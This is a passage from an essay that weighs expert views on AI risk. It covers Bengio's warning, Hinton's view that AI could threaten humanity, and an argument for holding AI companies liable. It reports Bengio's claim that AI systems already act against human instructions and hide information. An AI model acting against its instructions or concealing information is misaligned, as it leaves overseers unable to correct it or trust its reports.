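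The best reply on Hernández's side comes from Bengio, a guest on his podcast, who told him in May 2026 that there was already evidence of AI systems acting against human instructions and hiding information. Sur reported this in an essay whose writer acknowledges using AI to write it. If Bengio is right, misuse by people with bad intentions can't be the only real risk, because a system could do harm that nobody asked for.

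Bengio compared training advanced AI to raising a tiger cub. The essay explains that a tiger can be dangerous without hating anyone. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, goes further. Onda Cero describes him as convinced that today's AI systems already have real intentions and could threaten humanity's existence.

None of this shows that AI will cause human extinction, and Canton could accept that some systems disobey instructions and still think extinction very unlikely. Disobedient systems also strengthen the SINC academics' case for liability, since companies decide how to train and test them before release. Hernández could agree with them about liability. A company that expects to pay for the damage its agents do has a strong reason to understand them better before releasing them.
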